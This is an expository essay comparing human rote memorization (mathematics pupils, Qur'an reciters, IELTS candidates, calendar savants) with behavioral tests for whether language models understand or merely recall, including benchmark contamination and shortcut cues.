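# What human rote expertise teaches about behavioral tests of comprehension

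## What is the difference between remembering an answer and understanding it?

Rote learning is memorizing by repetition, without attention to meaning. Some people seem to use it to recite books in languages they cannot speak, name the weekday of almost any date, or score highly in exams after coaching in a subject they barely know. Psychologists and teachers have devised tests to find out whether such people understand the material or have only memorized it. The same question now arises about AI language models, which answer exam questions well after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Behavioral tests of comprehension try to settle the question by looking at answers, errors and reactions to changed questions, without examining the inside of the brain or the program.

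### Four ways to the same answer

Someone asked what day of the week 25 December 2026 falls on can arrive at the correct answer, Friday, in at least four ways.

One person saw the date on a wall calendar last week and remembers it. This is verbatim recall, which means repeating material as she first saw it. If she can only recall that date, she cannot say what day of the week 17 December is.

Another person has memorized the seven possible layouts of a month and a list of which one fits each month from 1950 to 2050. He finds the layout that begins on a Tuesday and reads off the weekday of the 25th. This is template use, which means filling or recombining stored patterns to answer new questions. He may never have thought about 17 December 2026, but he will correctly say it is a Thursday. He can't answer for Christmas Day 2090, because his list ends in 2050.

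A schoolgirl has learned a procedure for finding the day of the week on which a date falls. She follows the steps and gets right answers without knowing why they work. For 25 December 2026, she adds the last two digits of the year (26), a quarter of that number rounded down (6), a code number for December (6) and the day of the month (25), then subtracts 1 because the date is in the 2000s. The total is 62, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, and 6 stands for Friday. The same steps give Monday for Christmas 2090. But none of them covers how to find the day on which 25 December 2026 would fall if nobody had added a leap day to the calendar after the year 2000.

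Her teacher can answer, because he knows what each number in the sum is for. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so a date moves forward one weekday each year, and each leap day moves it one more. A quarter of 26, rounded down to 6, counts the leap days. He leaves out that 6 and gets 56, which divides by 7 exactly. A remainder of 0 means Saturday. Understanding, in this sense, means grasping why an answer is right and being able to apply that when the form, range or kind of question changes. Whether a person or program has any conscious experience of understanding is a separate question.

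Verbatim recall, template use, procedure and understanding are levels of flexibility within one subject, each able to handle more changes to the question than the one before. One person can use several of them. The teacher may also remember Friday from a wall calendar, and on most days he probably does the sum without thinking about leap days. Someone who has all four will normally use whichever is quickest. A tester therefore has to distinguish how a person produced this answer from what that person could do if the question changed. Proof that the teacher recalled "Friday" would show how he got the answer, but not whether he understands the calendar. The same caution applies to calendar savants, people with a striking gift for naming the weekday of a given date, often alongside a developmental disability.

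### Rules without reasons

Mathematics teachers have argued for decades about the line between procedure and understanding. *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding* (Skemp, 1976) draws it using two terms that Skemp credits to Stieg Mellin-Olsen. Relational understanding is "knowing both what to do and why". Instrumental understanding is having a rule and being able to use it. Skemp had not previously counted this as understanding, but he came to see that many pupils and teachers used the word that way. For example, a child who has just completed a page of problems by multiplying length by breadth will point to his correct answers if told that he does not understand area.

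Peter Burney, a student teacher, suspected that his class was in this position. He asked for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards, and the children said 300 square centimetres. When he asked why it was not 300 square yards, they said that area is always in square centimetres. The correct area is about 27,400 square centimetres. Skemp tried to help a boy who had learned to multiply decimals by dropping the points, multiplying the whole numbers and putting back the same total number of decimal places. The boy used the same method for division, and got 0.08 instead of 8 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6. He had also learned to find the third angle of a triangle by subtracting the sum of the other two from 180 degrees. This gave him ten right answers in a row, but when the exercise moved on to exterior angles, he kept using the method and got the next five wrong.

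Skemp did not think the boy was stupid. The boy was extending what he knew in a sensible direction, but he had no indication of where it stopped applying. These anecdotes show that a pupil can give ten correct answers without understanding the rule behind them, and that a single question outside the rule's range can reveal this. They cover only a handful of pupils, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

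But Skemp noted that one extra rule, that both lengths must be in the same unit, would have prevented the mistake in Burney's class. A child who had memorized that rule would pass the field question with no better idea of what an area is. A further question therefore tests for understanding only if the child has not been taught a rule that answers it.

Skemp's best-known illustration is about finding his way around a town. On his first stay he learned a few fixed routes, such as the one from his lodgings to a colleague's office. Later he wandered about to build up a mental map. Anyone watching him walk from A to B would have struggled to tell which he was doing. But after a wrong turn, a walker who knows only the route is lost, while one with a map still knows where he is and can correct himself. So a tester can learn from how someone recovers from a mistake, as well as from whether the first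 answer was right.

Skemp also saw rules as useful, because applying one is often faster and more reliable than working from first principles. For this reason, even mathematicians who know why a rule works often think instrumentally. He wanted pupils to know the separate rules for triangles, rectangles and parallelograms, and also how those rules are related.

### Memorizing in order to understand

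Despite stories like these, research on Chinese students gives good reason to doubt that memorization is a symptom of missing understanding. Watkins and van Aalst (2014), in *Comparing Ways of Learning*, set out the puzzle as a syllogism: Asian students use rote learning more than Western students do; rote learning leads to poor results; therefore Asian students should get poorer results. But students from Singapore, Japan, Taiwan and Hong Kong consistently outperform those of almost all other countries in international comparisons, so at least one premise must be false.

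The evidence for heavy rote learning came largely from teachers and examiners. In Hong Kong, examiners complained that hundreds of candidates from one school would give the same long answer. But Watkins and van Aalst argue that many Western observers confused rote learning with repetitive learning, which looks similar from across a classroom. Rote learning is memorizing without thought or understanding, while repetitive learning uses repetition to remember the material and understand it better.

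Marton, Wen and Nagle (1996), in *Views on learning in different cultures*, compared interviews with 28 university students in Nanjing and 16 in Uruguay. Of the Chinese students, 26 said they first worked out what a text meant and then memorized it, and 21 said that rereading deepened their understanding. The Chinese students distinguished mechanical memorization from a meaningful kind. Almost all the Uruguayans equated memorizing with rote learning and saw it as the opposite of understanding. Dahlin and Watkins (2000), in *The role of repetition in the processes of memorising and understanding*, found a similar contrast between 48 Chinese and 18 German pupils at secondary schools in Hong Kong. The German pupils tended to play down the role of repetition in understanding, while some of the Chinese pupils described going over a text with "attentive effort", looking for meanings they had missed.

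Interviews record what students believe about their learning, which may not be how they learn. Hoosain's experiment in *Memorization of Classical Chinese* tested learning more directly. Participants studied Chinese passages, some in literary and some in colloquial style, and were told to learn them either by rote or for meaning. Those told to learn by rote reproduced the wording better and understood the passages equally well, so trying to memorize the exact words need not reduce comprehension. This may not hold for material that means nothing to the learner, because readers almost inevitably absorb some of the meaning of a text in a language they know.

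One teacher's change of mind shows how the misjudgment happens. Chan and Mousley (2005), in *Using Word Problems in Malaysian Mathematics Education*, describe computing students, mostly from Chinese-language schools, at a private college where Chan taught. The compound interest formula contains a number *k*, the number of times a year that the bank pays interest. One student, told that "semi" means half, concluded that *k* was a half. The class then copied down a list: annually 1, semi-annually 2, quarterly 4, monthly 12. Chan thought they were surface learners who wanted facts rather than meaning. She began to doubt this judgment when students in a later class told her that they preferred abstract exercises to word problems because the hard ones made them think. She eventually heard both attitudes from students on the same course. Suet Yen liked to remember a few model solutions and match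 each question to one of them, which is template use. Yew Loon preferred to find a method for each question, and asked what happens when a new type of question fits none of the models.

Chan and Mousley also report that the students who drilled hardest did best in the exams. That is weaker evidence, because drilling could equally have given them a good stock of procedures.

Not all of this memorizing leads to understanding. Morrison (2006), in *Paradox Lost*, objects that plain rote learning is common too, and that Chinese students and teachers say so themselves. In research he did with a colleague, one respondent said of students that "after testing they forget all". He also doubts that such a varied population has a single way of learning. Both sides can be right. A student reciting a text may be on the way to understanding it, may already understand it, or may be memorizing it only until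 an exam, and the recitation alone doesn't show which.

### How a probe can go wrong

A probe is a task, or a change to a task, meant to show how someone produced a correct answer. The 20-centimetre field and the calendar without leap days are both probes.

The quality of a probe depends on its validity, the degree to which the evidence supports the conclusion a tester draws from the result. Validity belongs to the conclusion more than to the test. A hundred questions about dates between 1950 and 2050 are an excellent test of whether someone can name weekdays in that period but a poor test of whether he can calculate them, since he could earn full marks from a memorized list. Getting the same score every time would not help, because someone using a memorized list would also score consistently.

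A tester who relies on a probe can make two errors. The first is to credit understanding that is absent, as when a teacher sees a page of correct areas and moves on to the next chapter. The second is to deny understanding that is present, as Western lecturers did when they saw Chinese students memorizing and assumed they were only memorizing. A wrong answer can also lead to the second error, since a child who understands area may get a question wrong because they don't know how many centimetres are in a yard.

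Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose that 100 people get the original Christmas question right and that 20 of them understand the calendar. All 100 then face the leap-day question. Of the 20, perhaps 18 answer correctly and two make arithmetic mistakes. The other 80 guess among seven days, so about 11 of them guess Saturday correctly. That makes 29 passes, of which only 62% reflect understanding. If people must also answer a second changed-calendar question correctly, the lucky guessers fall from 11 to about two, and nearly nine in ten passes reflect understanding. But two more people who understand the calendar will make a mistake, so the test will wrongly fail four of them instead of two.

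The calculation doesn't hold if some of the 80 have been coached. If a tutor has told 40 of them to leave out the quarter whenever leap days disappear, those 40 pass every question of this kind, however many the tester asks. Asking more questions makes passing by luck less likely, but the tester needs a different kind of question to detect coaching.

### Language models and contamination

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, called the training text, by adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as questions paired with good answers. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share each model gets right.

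Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that this helps because a model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass through its network, while a hard problem may need a search of unpredictable length. The model can use written steps to record a partial result, build on it, and stop when the problem is solved.

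Nwadike and colleagues also argue that a model's accuracy is poor evidence of how it reached its answers. Some benchmark questions require little more than recalling a definition, such as that "appeal to ignorance" is the name for the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Others contain a shortcut, a cue that lets a model find the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. In one question, Sammy wants to go "where the people were", and a model can pick the correct option, "populated areas", just by associating "people" with "populated".

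They call success by learned association "comprehension", which can confuse readers because such success is much closer to template use than to understanding as defined above. What they call reasoning doesn't match understanding exactly either, because a model can carry out a long search through correct steps by following a rule whose justification it could not use anywhere else.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can turn a test of reasoning into a test of verbatim recall, much as having seen the wall calendar can for a person. Nwadike and colleagues describe a milder problem, task contamination, in which the training data contains a benchmark's practice examples but not its test questions. In their example, one model has trained on three school mathematics problems of a certain style and another on 10,000. The first may have to reason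 through its fourth problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern to solve its 10,001st, much as coached pupils come to recognize the questions of an exam they have practised for months.

Contamination takes away a correct answer's value as evidence that a model understands. It does not prove that the model lacks understanding, just as the wall calendar does not prove that the teacher lacks it. A tester can usually find out which textbook a pupil's class used and choose a problem that is not in it. But few outsiders can search a leading model's training text, so a question the tester believes is new may have appeared there many times.

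## What does reciting a language show about knowing it?

Many Muslims who do not speak Arabic can recite the whole Qur'an in Arabic. It contains about 77,000 words of Classical Arabic, an old form that even speakers of modern Arabic find hard to follow without training. A person who has memorized all of it is called a hafiz, which means "guardian", and has a duty never to change a word. Saleem (2015), in *Does memorization without comprehension result in language learning?*, describes how memorizers from Pashto- and Urdu-speaking families learn to pronounce the words without learning what they mean. They learn the Arabic letters and their sounds, then read the whole book aloud before they begin to memorize it.

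Hoosain's rote learners knew the language of the passages they memorized. Pashto and Urdu speakers who recite Arabic without having studied it can understand much less of it, mainly religious terms and words their own languages have borrowed. Their recitation is about as close as people can come to verbatim recall without understanding.

### Equal recall with and without Arabic

Black, Mushtaq and colleagues (2020), in *Does learning the Qur'an improve memory capacity?*, tested whether years of memorizing strengthen memory in general. They compared ten hafiz with twelve other Muslims and ten non-Muslims, and found no difference in how well the groups learned word lists and abstract designs. Five of the ten hafiz did not understand Arabic, which allowed an unplanned comparison with the other five.

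Each person heard between 15 and 40 seconds of a recording of the Qur'an and was asked to continue reciting from where it stopped. The hafiz who understood Arabic scored 12.8 on average, and those who did not scored 12.4. Another task had 30 sets of three Arabic passages, with only one passage in each set coming from the Qur'an. The two groups picked the right passage an average of 28.8 and 28.6 times, respectively.

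Each group had five participants, who rated their own Arabic, and the researchers ran no statistical test on the difference. The passage-picking scores were also so close to the maximum that knowing Arabic could hardly have raised them. Knowing Arabic may have made the learning quicker, but the reported learning times, from two years to 26, vary too much to tell. These limits matter little for the main point, because the five participants without Arabic still memorized the text. People can therefore memorize on this scale without understanding the text, so flawless recitation is no evidence that the reciter follows the words.

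Knowing Arabic did seem to help the Muslims who had not memorized the book. Those who understood Arabic picked the right passage about 20 times out of 30, and those who did not picked it 11 times, where guessing would average 10. So the same task can measure memory in one person and knowledge of a language in another.

### Sorting verses and judging grammar

Saleem tested whether reciters of the Qur'an pick up Arabic grammar without trying. Psychologists have good reason to expect this, because people who hear enough of a language begin to notice which forms go together. He tested eleven men from mosques in Cardiff, none of whom had taken Arabic lessons. Nine had memorized the whole Qur'an and two a large part of it.

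Saleem first tested the men's memory. Each man sorted 45 cards by whether the sentence on them came from the Qur'an. Fifteen had verses he had memorized, and the other 30 had Classical Arabic from about the same period. Together the men recognized 156 of 165 verses and mistook only 30 of 330 other sentences for verses. Several would read two or three words of a verse and keep reciting until Saleem stopped them. They read the unfamiliar sentences haltingly and sometimes struggled to pronounce them.

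The men then sorted the 30 sentences from outside the Qur'an into correct and incorrect. Fifteen contained an error of gender, number or case (the word ending that marks a noun's role in the sentence). Saleem had put the errors in these sentences, with the help of an Arabic scholar at Oxford, because altering a verse would have been blasphemous. He chose errors that a person could notice without knowing what the words meant. An English equivalent is "She washed himself", which should sound wrong to anyone who has often heard "she" with "herself" and never with "himself".

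The men were right 157 times out of 330, or 48%, and no individual did reliably better than chance. They accepted 58% of the correct sentences and 62% of the incorrect ones.

Finally, Saleem asked each man to find the mistakes in the sentences he had rejected. Together, the men had rejected 62 faulty sentences. Saleem's record of the individual answers shows that they pointed to the faulty word in 17 of these and could correct five, though his summary tables give 20 instead of 17. Four of the men had rejected 21 faulty sentences and found the error in 11. Saleem's printed examples have about nine words each, so pointing at random would have found only two or three of those 21 errors. These four men may have learned something that did not show in their sorting. But they are the best four of eleven, and Saleem, who had prepared the sentences, could have given unintended hints when he prompted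 them with questions such as which half sounded wrong.

A bigger problem with the sorting test is that people who know some of the grammar can still score at chance. Saleem also gave the test to four memorizers who had grown up speaking Palestinian Arabic, expecting them to do better. They got 59 out of 120 right, yet three of them could explain most of the errors they did find, so they clearly knew some of the grammar. A chance score therefore cannot show that the men from Pashto- and Urdu-speaking families knew none of it.

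### Memorizers who did pick up grammar

An American study found the opposite. Zuhurudeen and Huang (2016), in *Effects of statistical learning on the acquisition of grammatical categories*, compared native English speakers who had memorized the Qur'an with people who had learned Arabic in a classroom. Participants had to tell unfamiliar nouns from unfamiliar verbs by the pronouns that appeared with them. In Arabic, the form for "your" attaches to nouns and a form for "I" attaches to verbs. The University of Maryland's *HESP Research Sheds Light on Grammar Acquisition in Children* gives an English parallel. A child who hears "her cat", "her bike" and "her train" can work out that the words after "her" belong together, even before knowing what they refer to.

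People who had memorized the Qur'an but didn't speak Arabic judged its grammar more accurately than people who had not memorized it, and classroom lessons made no difference. Mental Floss' *Qur'an Memorizers Who Don't Speak Arabic Learn Grammar from Statistics Alone* reports that memorizers without lessons did best, although they could not explain the rules they used.

In Zuhurudeen's 2013 thesis, an earlier version of the study, everyone listened to Arabic phrases for five minutes before judging anything, a step that Saleem's test lacked. Even people who had never studied or memorized Arabic learned something from this. Similarly, in *Complexity, Training Paradigm Design, and the Contribution of Memory Subsystems*, people who first listened briefly to an unfamiliar language got 61% of grammar questions right, against 43% for people who went straight to the test. So some of the knowledge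 Zuhurudeen and Huang measured probably came from the five minutes of listening. But every group heard the same phrases, so the listening alone cannot explain why the memorizers did better. Either they already knew some of the patterns, or years of reciting had prepared them to learn the patterns faster.

The two studies also tested different kinds of grammar. Telling nouns from verbs requires noticing which small pieces attach to which words, and a reciter meets those combinations constantly. Spotting the errors in Saleem's study often required comparing words some distance apart. The men he tested did best with errors of gender, rejecting 29 of 55 faulty sentences, against 19 for number and 14 for case. In four of the five gender sentences, the clashing words stood side by side or the sentence repeated the correct form. That fits the idea that memorizers pick up local patterns first. But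 the men missed case errors most, even though these often came straight after a preposition, which should have made them easy to notice.

People may also learn more about a rule from memorizing a text that shows it plainly. Saleem describes an experiment by Yu in which learners of English memorized a paragraph with two examples of "despite the fact that". Those given simple sentences learned more about the construction than those given complicated ones, and learners who received an explanation of the rule did well.

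Zuhurudeen gave her participants two phrases and asked which was grammatical, whereas Saleem's men judged one sentence at a time. Choosing between two helps people who tend to accept whatever they hear. Saleem's men had this tendency, but it cannot explain their result, because they accepted slightly more of the bad sentences than of the good ones. A choice may also have helped by drawing attention to where the two versions differ. Without that help, four of Saleem's men complained about the spelling of sentences that had no spelling mistakes. Saleem considered showing two versions of each sentence, but worried that it would be too easy and that guessers would be right half the time, as they were on the test he used.

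Saleem tested only eleven men and stopped recruiting because their results were so alike. They got 48% of 330 judgments right, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, or somewhat more because the judgments come from a few men and a few sentences. A larger group might have revealed a slight ability, but these men's true accuracy is unlikely to be as high as 60%.

Saleem (2018), in *Formulaic Memorization as Barrier to Language Learning*, proposes that memorizers avoid noticing patterns because someone who knows how a language works will fill a gap in memory with a guess, and a wrong guess changes a sacred text. He compares the memorizer to a walker who keeps to one path for fear of getting lost, much like Skemp on his fixed routes through town. In studies by Fitzpatrick and Wray that Saleem describes, language learners did add their own mistakes to sentences that a native speaker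 had written for them to memorize. But Saleem did not measure whether the men in Cardiff were avoiding patterns, and the memorizers in the American study, who had learned the same sacred text, picked up patterns anyway.

In *Visual Word Processing of Non-Arabic-speaking Qur'anic Memorisers*, Faizal (2019) tested how Qur'an readers and memorizers in Singapore recognized and pronounced written words, without asking them to judge grammar. Most Arabic words combine a root, usually three consonants that carry the basic meaning, with a pattern that turns the root into, say, a place or a person. For example, the root k-t-b, which has to do with writing, appears in *maktab* (office) and *kātib* (writer). Faizal found signs that people learn the patterns mainly by meeting them often, while learning the roots depends more on knowing what some of the words mean.

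These studies suggest that long recitation teaches people something about the forms of a language, particularly small patterns within words and between neighbouring words, but it doesn't seem to teach them enough to judge the grammar of a whole new sentence. Giving the same memorizers both grammar tests, with only half of them hearing the five-minute sample, would settle much of the disagreement. Even the better result is far from showing understanding, because a person can sort nouns from verbs perfectly without knowing what a sentence is about.

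### Memorized phrases in an English exam

Exam candidates who memorize English usually know some of it, which makes them harder to assess than a reciter with no Arabic. Alison Wray, who supervised Saleem's thesis, had earlier studied such candidates with Christine Pegg. Their paper, *The effect of memorized learning on the writing scores* (2009), looked at essays from IELTS, an English exam whose markers reward language that sounds native. But a beginner can write out a memorized sentence perfectly, while a better learner makes mistakes building the same sentence.

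Wray and Pegg developed a way to profile an essay by separating text that probably reflects the candidate's own English from text that may not. In an essay on whether cities should ban cars, a candidate may copy a phrase from the question, then write "There are three reasons for claiming that", which Wray and Pegg would call generic because it fits almost any essay. The clause "the bus are always full in morning" contains errors, so it is probably the candidate's own work. "Commuters would switch to the train" is correct and specific to the topic, which makes it better evidence of ability than the generic phrase.

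Wray and Pegg applied the procedure to 233 old essays by Chinese candidates. Essays in higher bands had fewer errors and more correct text specific to the topic. The amount of copied and generic text was about the same across bands, except at one test centre. An examiner can therefore learn very little from a stock opening, and the useful evidence is in what candidates write between the stock phrases. Wray and Pegg used the average profiles as norms for examining one essay already known to be problematic and three that were odd in milder ways. They also drew up a simpler version of the procedure for examiners.

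An unusual profile can justify a closer look, but it can't prove where a sentence came from. Native speakers also memorize phrases for structuring essays, so a candidate who does the same may simply be writing as they do. Conversely, a candidate who guessed the topic and memorized a whole essay on it would produce plenty of correct, specific text, which the profile would count in his favour. The norms also depend on examiners' marks, and memorized text may already have impressed some of those examiners.

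Candidates may well understand what they have memorized. Wray and Pegg cite Ding's interviews with three winners of a national English-speaking competition in China, whose school had made them recite long texts with the exact intonation of a recording. One of them said that "what had been memorized became our own language". The review *Memorization strategy and foreign language learning* describes interviews with 62 students and teachers who likewise said memorizing texts helped with phrases, sentence structure and grammar. Unlike most Qur'an memorizers who don't know Arabic, the students in both cases had chances to use what they memorized, or lessons to go with it.

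### Repeating a sentence that is too long to parrot

In elicited imitation, learners can't prepare, because they hear a new sentence once and have to repeat it. The sentence is too long to remember as a string of sounds, so they have to understand it and rebuild it with the grammar they know. Testers often ask a question about the content before the learner repeats the sentence, so that the memory of the sound has time to fade.

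Some of the sentences contain mistakes. Suppose the tester says, "The woman who live next door has worked at the hospital for twenty years." A fluent speaker will often say "lives" when repeating it, sometimes without noticing the error. A learner who has not mastered the "-s" ending may keep "live" or lose half the sentence. In this test, a corrected sentence can therefore be better evidence of knowledge than an exact copy. Fitzpatrick and Wray's learners likewise rebuilt sentences they thought they had memorized, but their grammar wasn't good enough to do it correctly.

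The test works only if the sentence is too long to repeat from sound alone. If it is short, or the listener has an exceptional memory for sound, an exact repetition is weak evidence of knowing the language. Someone who knows the grammar may still fail to repeat a long sentence because they are tired or have a poor memory. Testers therefore use sentences of several lengths, and pair faulty sentences with correct ones.

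Elicited imitation in this form would not work on a language model, because the model can refer back to every word of the sentence while it writes its answer and doesn't need to rebuild the sentence. If it changes "live" to "lives", it may know the rule, but copying the mistake would only show that it had followed the instruction to repeat.

### Models that memorize first and generalize later

Researchers can control what a model memorizes and what it learns afterwards. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) invented 100 pairs for each of five relations, such as a person and that person's mother, so that no model could have seen them before. They first trained a model to complete each pair when given its first half and a meaningless symbol. Given "Gene Finley" and the symbol, for example, it learned to produce "Cody Ross", with no indication that the symbol stood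 for "mother". Then they fine-tuned it on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", and tested whether it could answer questions about the rest.

In the main experiment, a small model was trained on all the pairs 20 times and then answered 36% of ordinary questions correctly. The researchers fine-tuned it once on 50 facts per relation, using only one wording of the question, and it then answered 76% of questions in new wordings correctly. Fine-tuning on all 100 facts with ten wordings raised this to 95%. The training questions were in English, but the model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Eight models from four families gave similar results.

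More rote practice made the later learning work better. In a test with facts about authors, accuracy on new wordings after fine-tuning was 35% with three prior passes through the pairs, 89% with six, and 98% with 20. After 20 passes, fine-tuning on a single fact was enough to reach 76%.

These percentages make the result look a little stronger than it is, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in a short passage of output. For facts left out of the fine-tuning, the probability the model gave to the right name rose from 0.18 to 0.79 with the wording used in training, but only from 0 to 0.17 with new wordings. Unrelated questions did not bring out the memorized names, so the model had learned more than to output "Cody Ross" whenever "Gene Finley" appeared.

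This is closer to template use than to the "genuine relational understanding" Wu and colleagues describe. The model had already learned in earlier training what a mother is and how people ask about one, and fine-tuning connected that knowledge to a table of memorized pairs. An English speaker who had memorized the same table would do much the same on hearing that the symbol means "mother". Someone who has memorized the Qur'an without knowing Arabic is in a harder position, because he lacks the language he would need to make sense of the text. The study also used simple invented facts and models that are small by 2026 standards, so it leaves open whether a model could make similar use of a memorized proof or essay.

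Still, the results suggest that material learned by rote can later be put to use. The model failed most of the questions before fine-tuning and passed most of them afterwards, though it had seen no new facts about the people in those questions. A tester who saw only the first result would have underestimated how useful the memorized material could become. The five minutes of Arabic phrases in the American study may have similarly given the memorizers a way to use patterns they had already stored.

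### Searching the training text

Wray and Pegg had to guess what a candidate had memorized, since nobody can search everything a person has read. A developer can search a model's training text, so in principle they could profile the model's answer by marking which parts come from the question, which also appear in the training text, and which appear in neither. Outsiders could do the same for models whose training text is public.

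A match would be better evidence than anything an IELTS examiner has, but the tester would still need a norm to compare it with. Any long answer in ordinary English will share phrases with billions of pages of writing. "On the other hand, it is important to consider" will turn up many thousands of times, and finding it there doesn't show how a model produced the rest of the answer. A match of several hundred words is far harder to explain as coincidence. For matches of intermediate length, the tester would need to know how much overlap is usual in answers to questions that could not have been in the model's training data, much as Wray and Pegg compared a suspicious essay with others in its band.

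The lack of a match is harder to interpret. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model that has memorized the pair "Angela Becker" and "Lisa Medina" produces the German sentence "Die Mutter von Angela Becker ist Lisa Medina". That sentence appears nowhere in the facts or questions they trained it on, so someone searching for matching wording would class it as the model's own. Searching for the two invented names together would easily find the memorized pair. But an author can restate an argument or a method of proof with every word changed, and then the searcher may not know what to look for.

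A search of a model's training text can partly replace Wray and Pegg's profile by identifying passages that a tester should not count as evidence of ability, but it cannot show that the model understands the rest.

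## Do savants remember answers or work them out?

Unlike a person reciting the Qur'an, who repeats a fixed text, a calendar savant answers questions, often about dates he has never been asked about before. His right answers could therefore come from memory, a method, or both. Asking him how he does it seldom settles this, because many savants are autistic people with limited speech, and few can state any rule of the calendar. Psychologists have instead studied which dates savants can answer, how long they take and what mistakes they make. The calendar suits this work because a researcher can calculate in advance what each method would get right and wrong.

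### How the calendar repeats

A year can begin on any of seven weekdays, and it either has a leap day or doesn't, so only 14 layouts are possible. Someone who knows all 14 and which years use each one can name the weekday of any date in those years. For example, 1969 was an ordinary year that began on a Wednesday. The first Moon landing, on 20 July, came 200 days, or 28 weeks and four days, after 1 January, so it fell on a Sunday. In 2025, which had the same layout, 20 July was also a Sunday.

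The layouts usually repeat every 28 years. In that time a date moves forward one weekday for each year and one more for each of the seven leap days. That makes 35 days, or exactly five weeks, so the date falls on its original weekday again. Century years can break the pattern because they have a leap day only if they are divisible by 400, so 2000 had one, but 1900 did not and 2100 will not. The whole calendar therefore repeats only after 400 years, which contain 97 leap days and add up to exactly 20,871 weeks.

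A tester can use the exception. 1 March 2072 is a Tuesday, so someone who relies on the 28-year rule will say that 1 March 2100 is also a Tuesday. It is a Monday, because 2100 has no 29 February. The rule still works for 1 February 2100, so a right answer for that date would not show whether the savant knows the exception. One wrong answer could be a guess, but a savant who is a day late on date after date in the 2100s is almost certainly using the rule without the exception. If he gets them all right, he may know about the exception, or he may have studied a calendar for those years.

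### Dates outside the practised range

Kennedy and Squire (2007), in *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants*, asked two people about thousands of dates. One of them, a man in his thirties known as RN, was right 78% of the time for the years 1971 to 1999. For 2008 to 2020 he scored 16.5%, where guessing would give about 14%. Yet each of those later years has the same calendar as the year 28 years before it, which falls within the period he knew well. He had learned the earlier calendars but did not know that they repeat.

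The other savant, DG, was nine when the tests began and knew the calendar for only a few years around that time. His score for 1993 jumped from 37% to 96% between two sessions less than three weeks apart, as if he had learned the whole year at once. By age 15 he was 94% accurate for 1985 to 2007 but only about 30% for the years on either side. His father reported that DG had lost interest in calendars and moved on to highway maps and the weather in various cities. Kennedy and Squire concluded that both savants had memorized the layouts, which is template use.

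Other savants go much further. In *The structure of savant calendrical knowledge*, Heavey, Hermelin and colleagues (2012) studied eight, most of whom could name the weekday for dates across a span of 100 to 260 years, and one across 25,000. Nobody has a printed calendar for that many years, so he must have used some regularity in the calendar.

He may not have needed much of one, though. In *It will happen on the 32nd of the month*, Budge describes a test by Richard Cowan and Neil O'Connor that ran as far as the year 820,000. Because 820,000 is divisible by 400, that year has the same calendar as 2000. Someone who knows the calendars for one 400-year cycle and can find a remainder can answer for any year, without knowing why the cycle is 400 years long.

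People with no savant skill can also learn to do this quickly. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* reports that they reached about 75% accuracy after 35 minutes of teaching, and that autistic people with savant skills learned the method no more accurately. So although success outside the practised range is good evidence against verbatim recall, it is weak evidence of understanding.

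### Why distant dates take longer

*Idiot savant calendrical calculators* (O'Connor and Hermelin, 1984), whose title uses a term then common, reports a 1983 test that timed eight savants on dates in 1963, 1973, 1983, 1986 and 1993. The savants were quickest for the current year and became much slower and less accurate as the dates moved further from it in either direction. O'Connor and Hermelin concluded that memory alone could not explain this. If savants only recalled the answers, dates in 1963 should take no longer than dates in 1983, but if they worked outwards from a year they knew, more distant years would take more steps.

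But memories also differ in strength. A savant sees this year's calendar every day and hears people mention its dates, while he may not have looked at the calendar for 1963 in years. People are slower and less accurate at recalling things they have practised less. Weaker memories would therefore produce the same slowing and rise in errors as a longer calculation.

The two explanations predict different response times for 1955, which is 28 years before 1983. A savant who used the 28-year rule could get from 1983 to 1955 in one step and answer faster than for 1963, whereas one who relied on a fading memory should answer more slowly than for 1963. None of the five years in the study was 28 years from the current year, so the published pattern fits either explanation.

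Equal response times for all dates are also ambiguous, because a savant could be recalling the answers or following a fixed procedure. The schoolgirl who divides the year by four and adds the result to a code for the month goes through the same steps for 1955 as for 1995, so she should take about as long on each.

Kennedy and Squire learned more from response times because they were testing for a specific method. A savant who memorized the weekday of the first of each month and counted on from there would take longer over the 8th than over the 2nd. DG was fastest on the first and last days of the month, but his times did not rise with distance from those days. Before he had mastered 1993, he knew the weekday of the first of most months but still got the other days wrong, although anyone counting from the first would have got them right. Kennedy and Squire suggest that he pictured the calendar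 page and read off the answer, and that the first and last days were the easiest to see.

### A savant who used two methods

FB, an Italian man, is the clearest case of a savant who both remembers and calculates. De Marco, Iavarone and Santoro (2015), in *Two Day-Date Processing Methods in an Autistic Savant Calendar Calculator*, describe tests that began in 2006, when he was 22. He answered questions about 492 dates between 1986 and 2026 and made six mistakes.

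Past dates took him 3.3 seconds on average, and dates in 1986 took no longer than dates in 2005. He often volunteered a memory with his answer. For instance, he said that 4 October 1998 was a Sunday and that the first episode of a soap opera was broadcast that day. Future dates took him 23.7 seconds on average, and more distant ones took longer. One date in May 2026 took nearly three minutes. For future dates he sometimes mentioned a rule, such as "Every 4 years, I have to move 5 days forward". The rule is correct because any four years in that range include one leap day.

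FB's slower answers for future dates could still reflect weaker memory, since he had studied calendars and might have looked at those for later years. De Marco and colleagues therefore gave him pairs of dates. In some pairs a rule connected the two dates, as with the same day and month five years apart, and in others the dates were unrelated. For future dates, he took 14.2 seconds over the first of two related dates and 5.3 seconds over the second. With unrelated dates he was no faster the second time (11.6 and 12.2 seconds). For past dates, a related question made no difference, presumably because he was already recalling the answer.

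This is better evidence of calculation than slowing with distance, because a faint memory of one date should not become stronger when someone mentions another. However, in half of the related pairs, both dates fell in the same year, so FB may have worked out or recalled that year's layout for the first question and read the second answer from it. The other half linked different years, and a speed-up there would show that he was using a rule to get from one year to another. De Marco and colleagues analyzed the two kinds together, so their result does not show how much each contributed.

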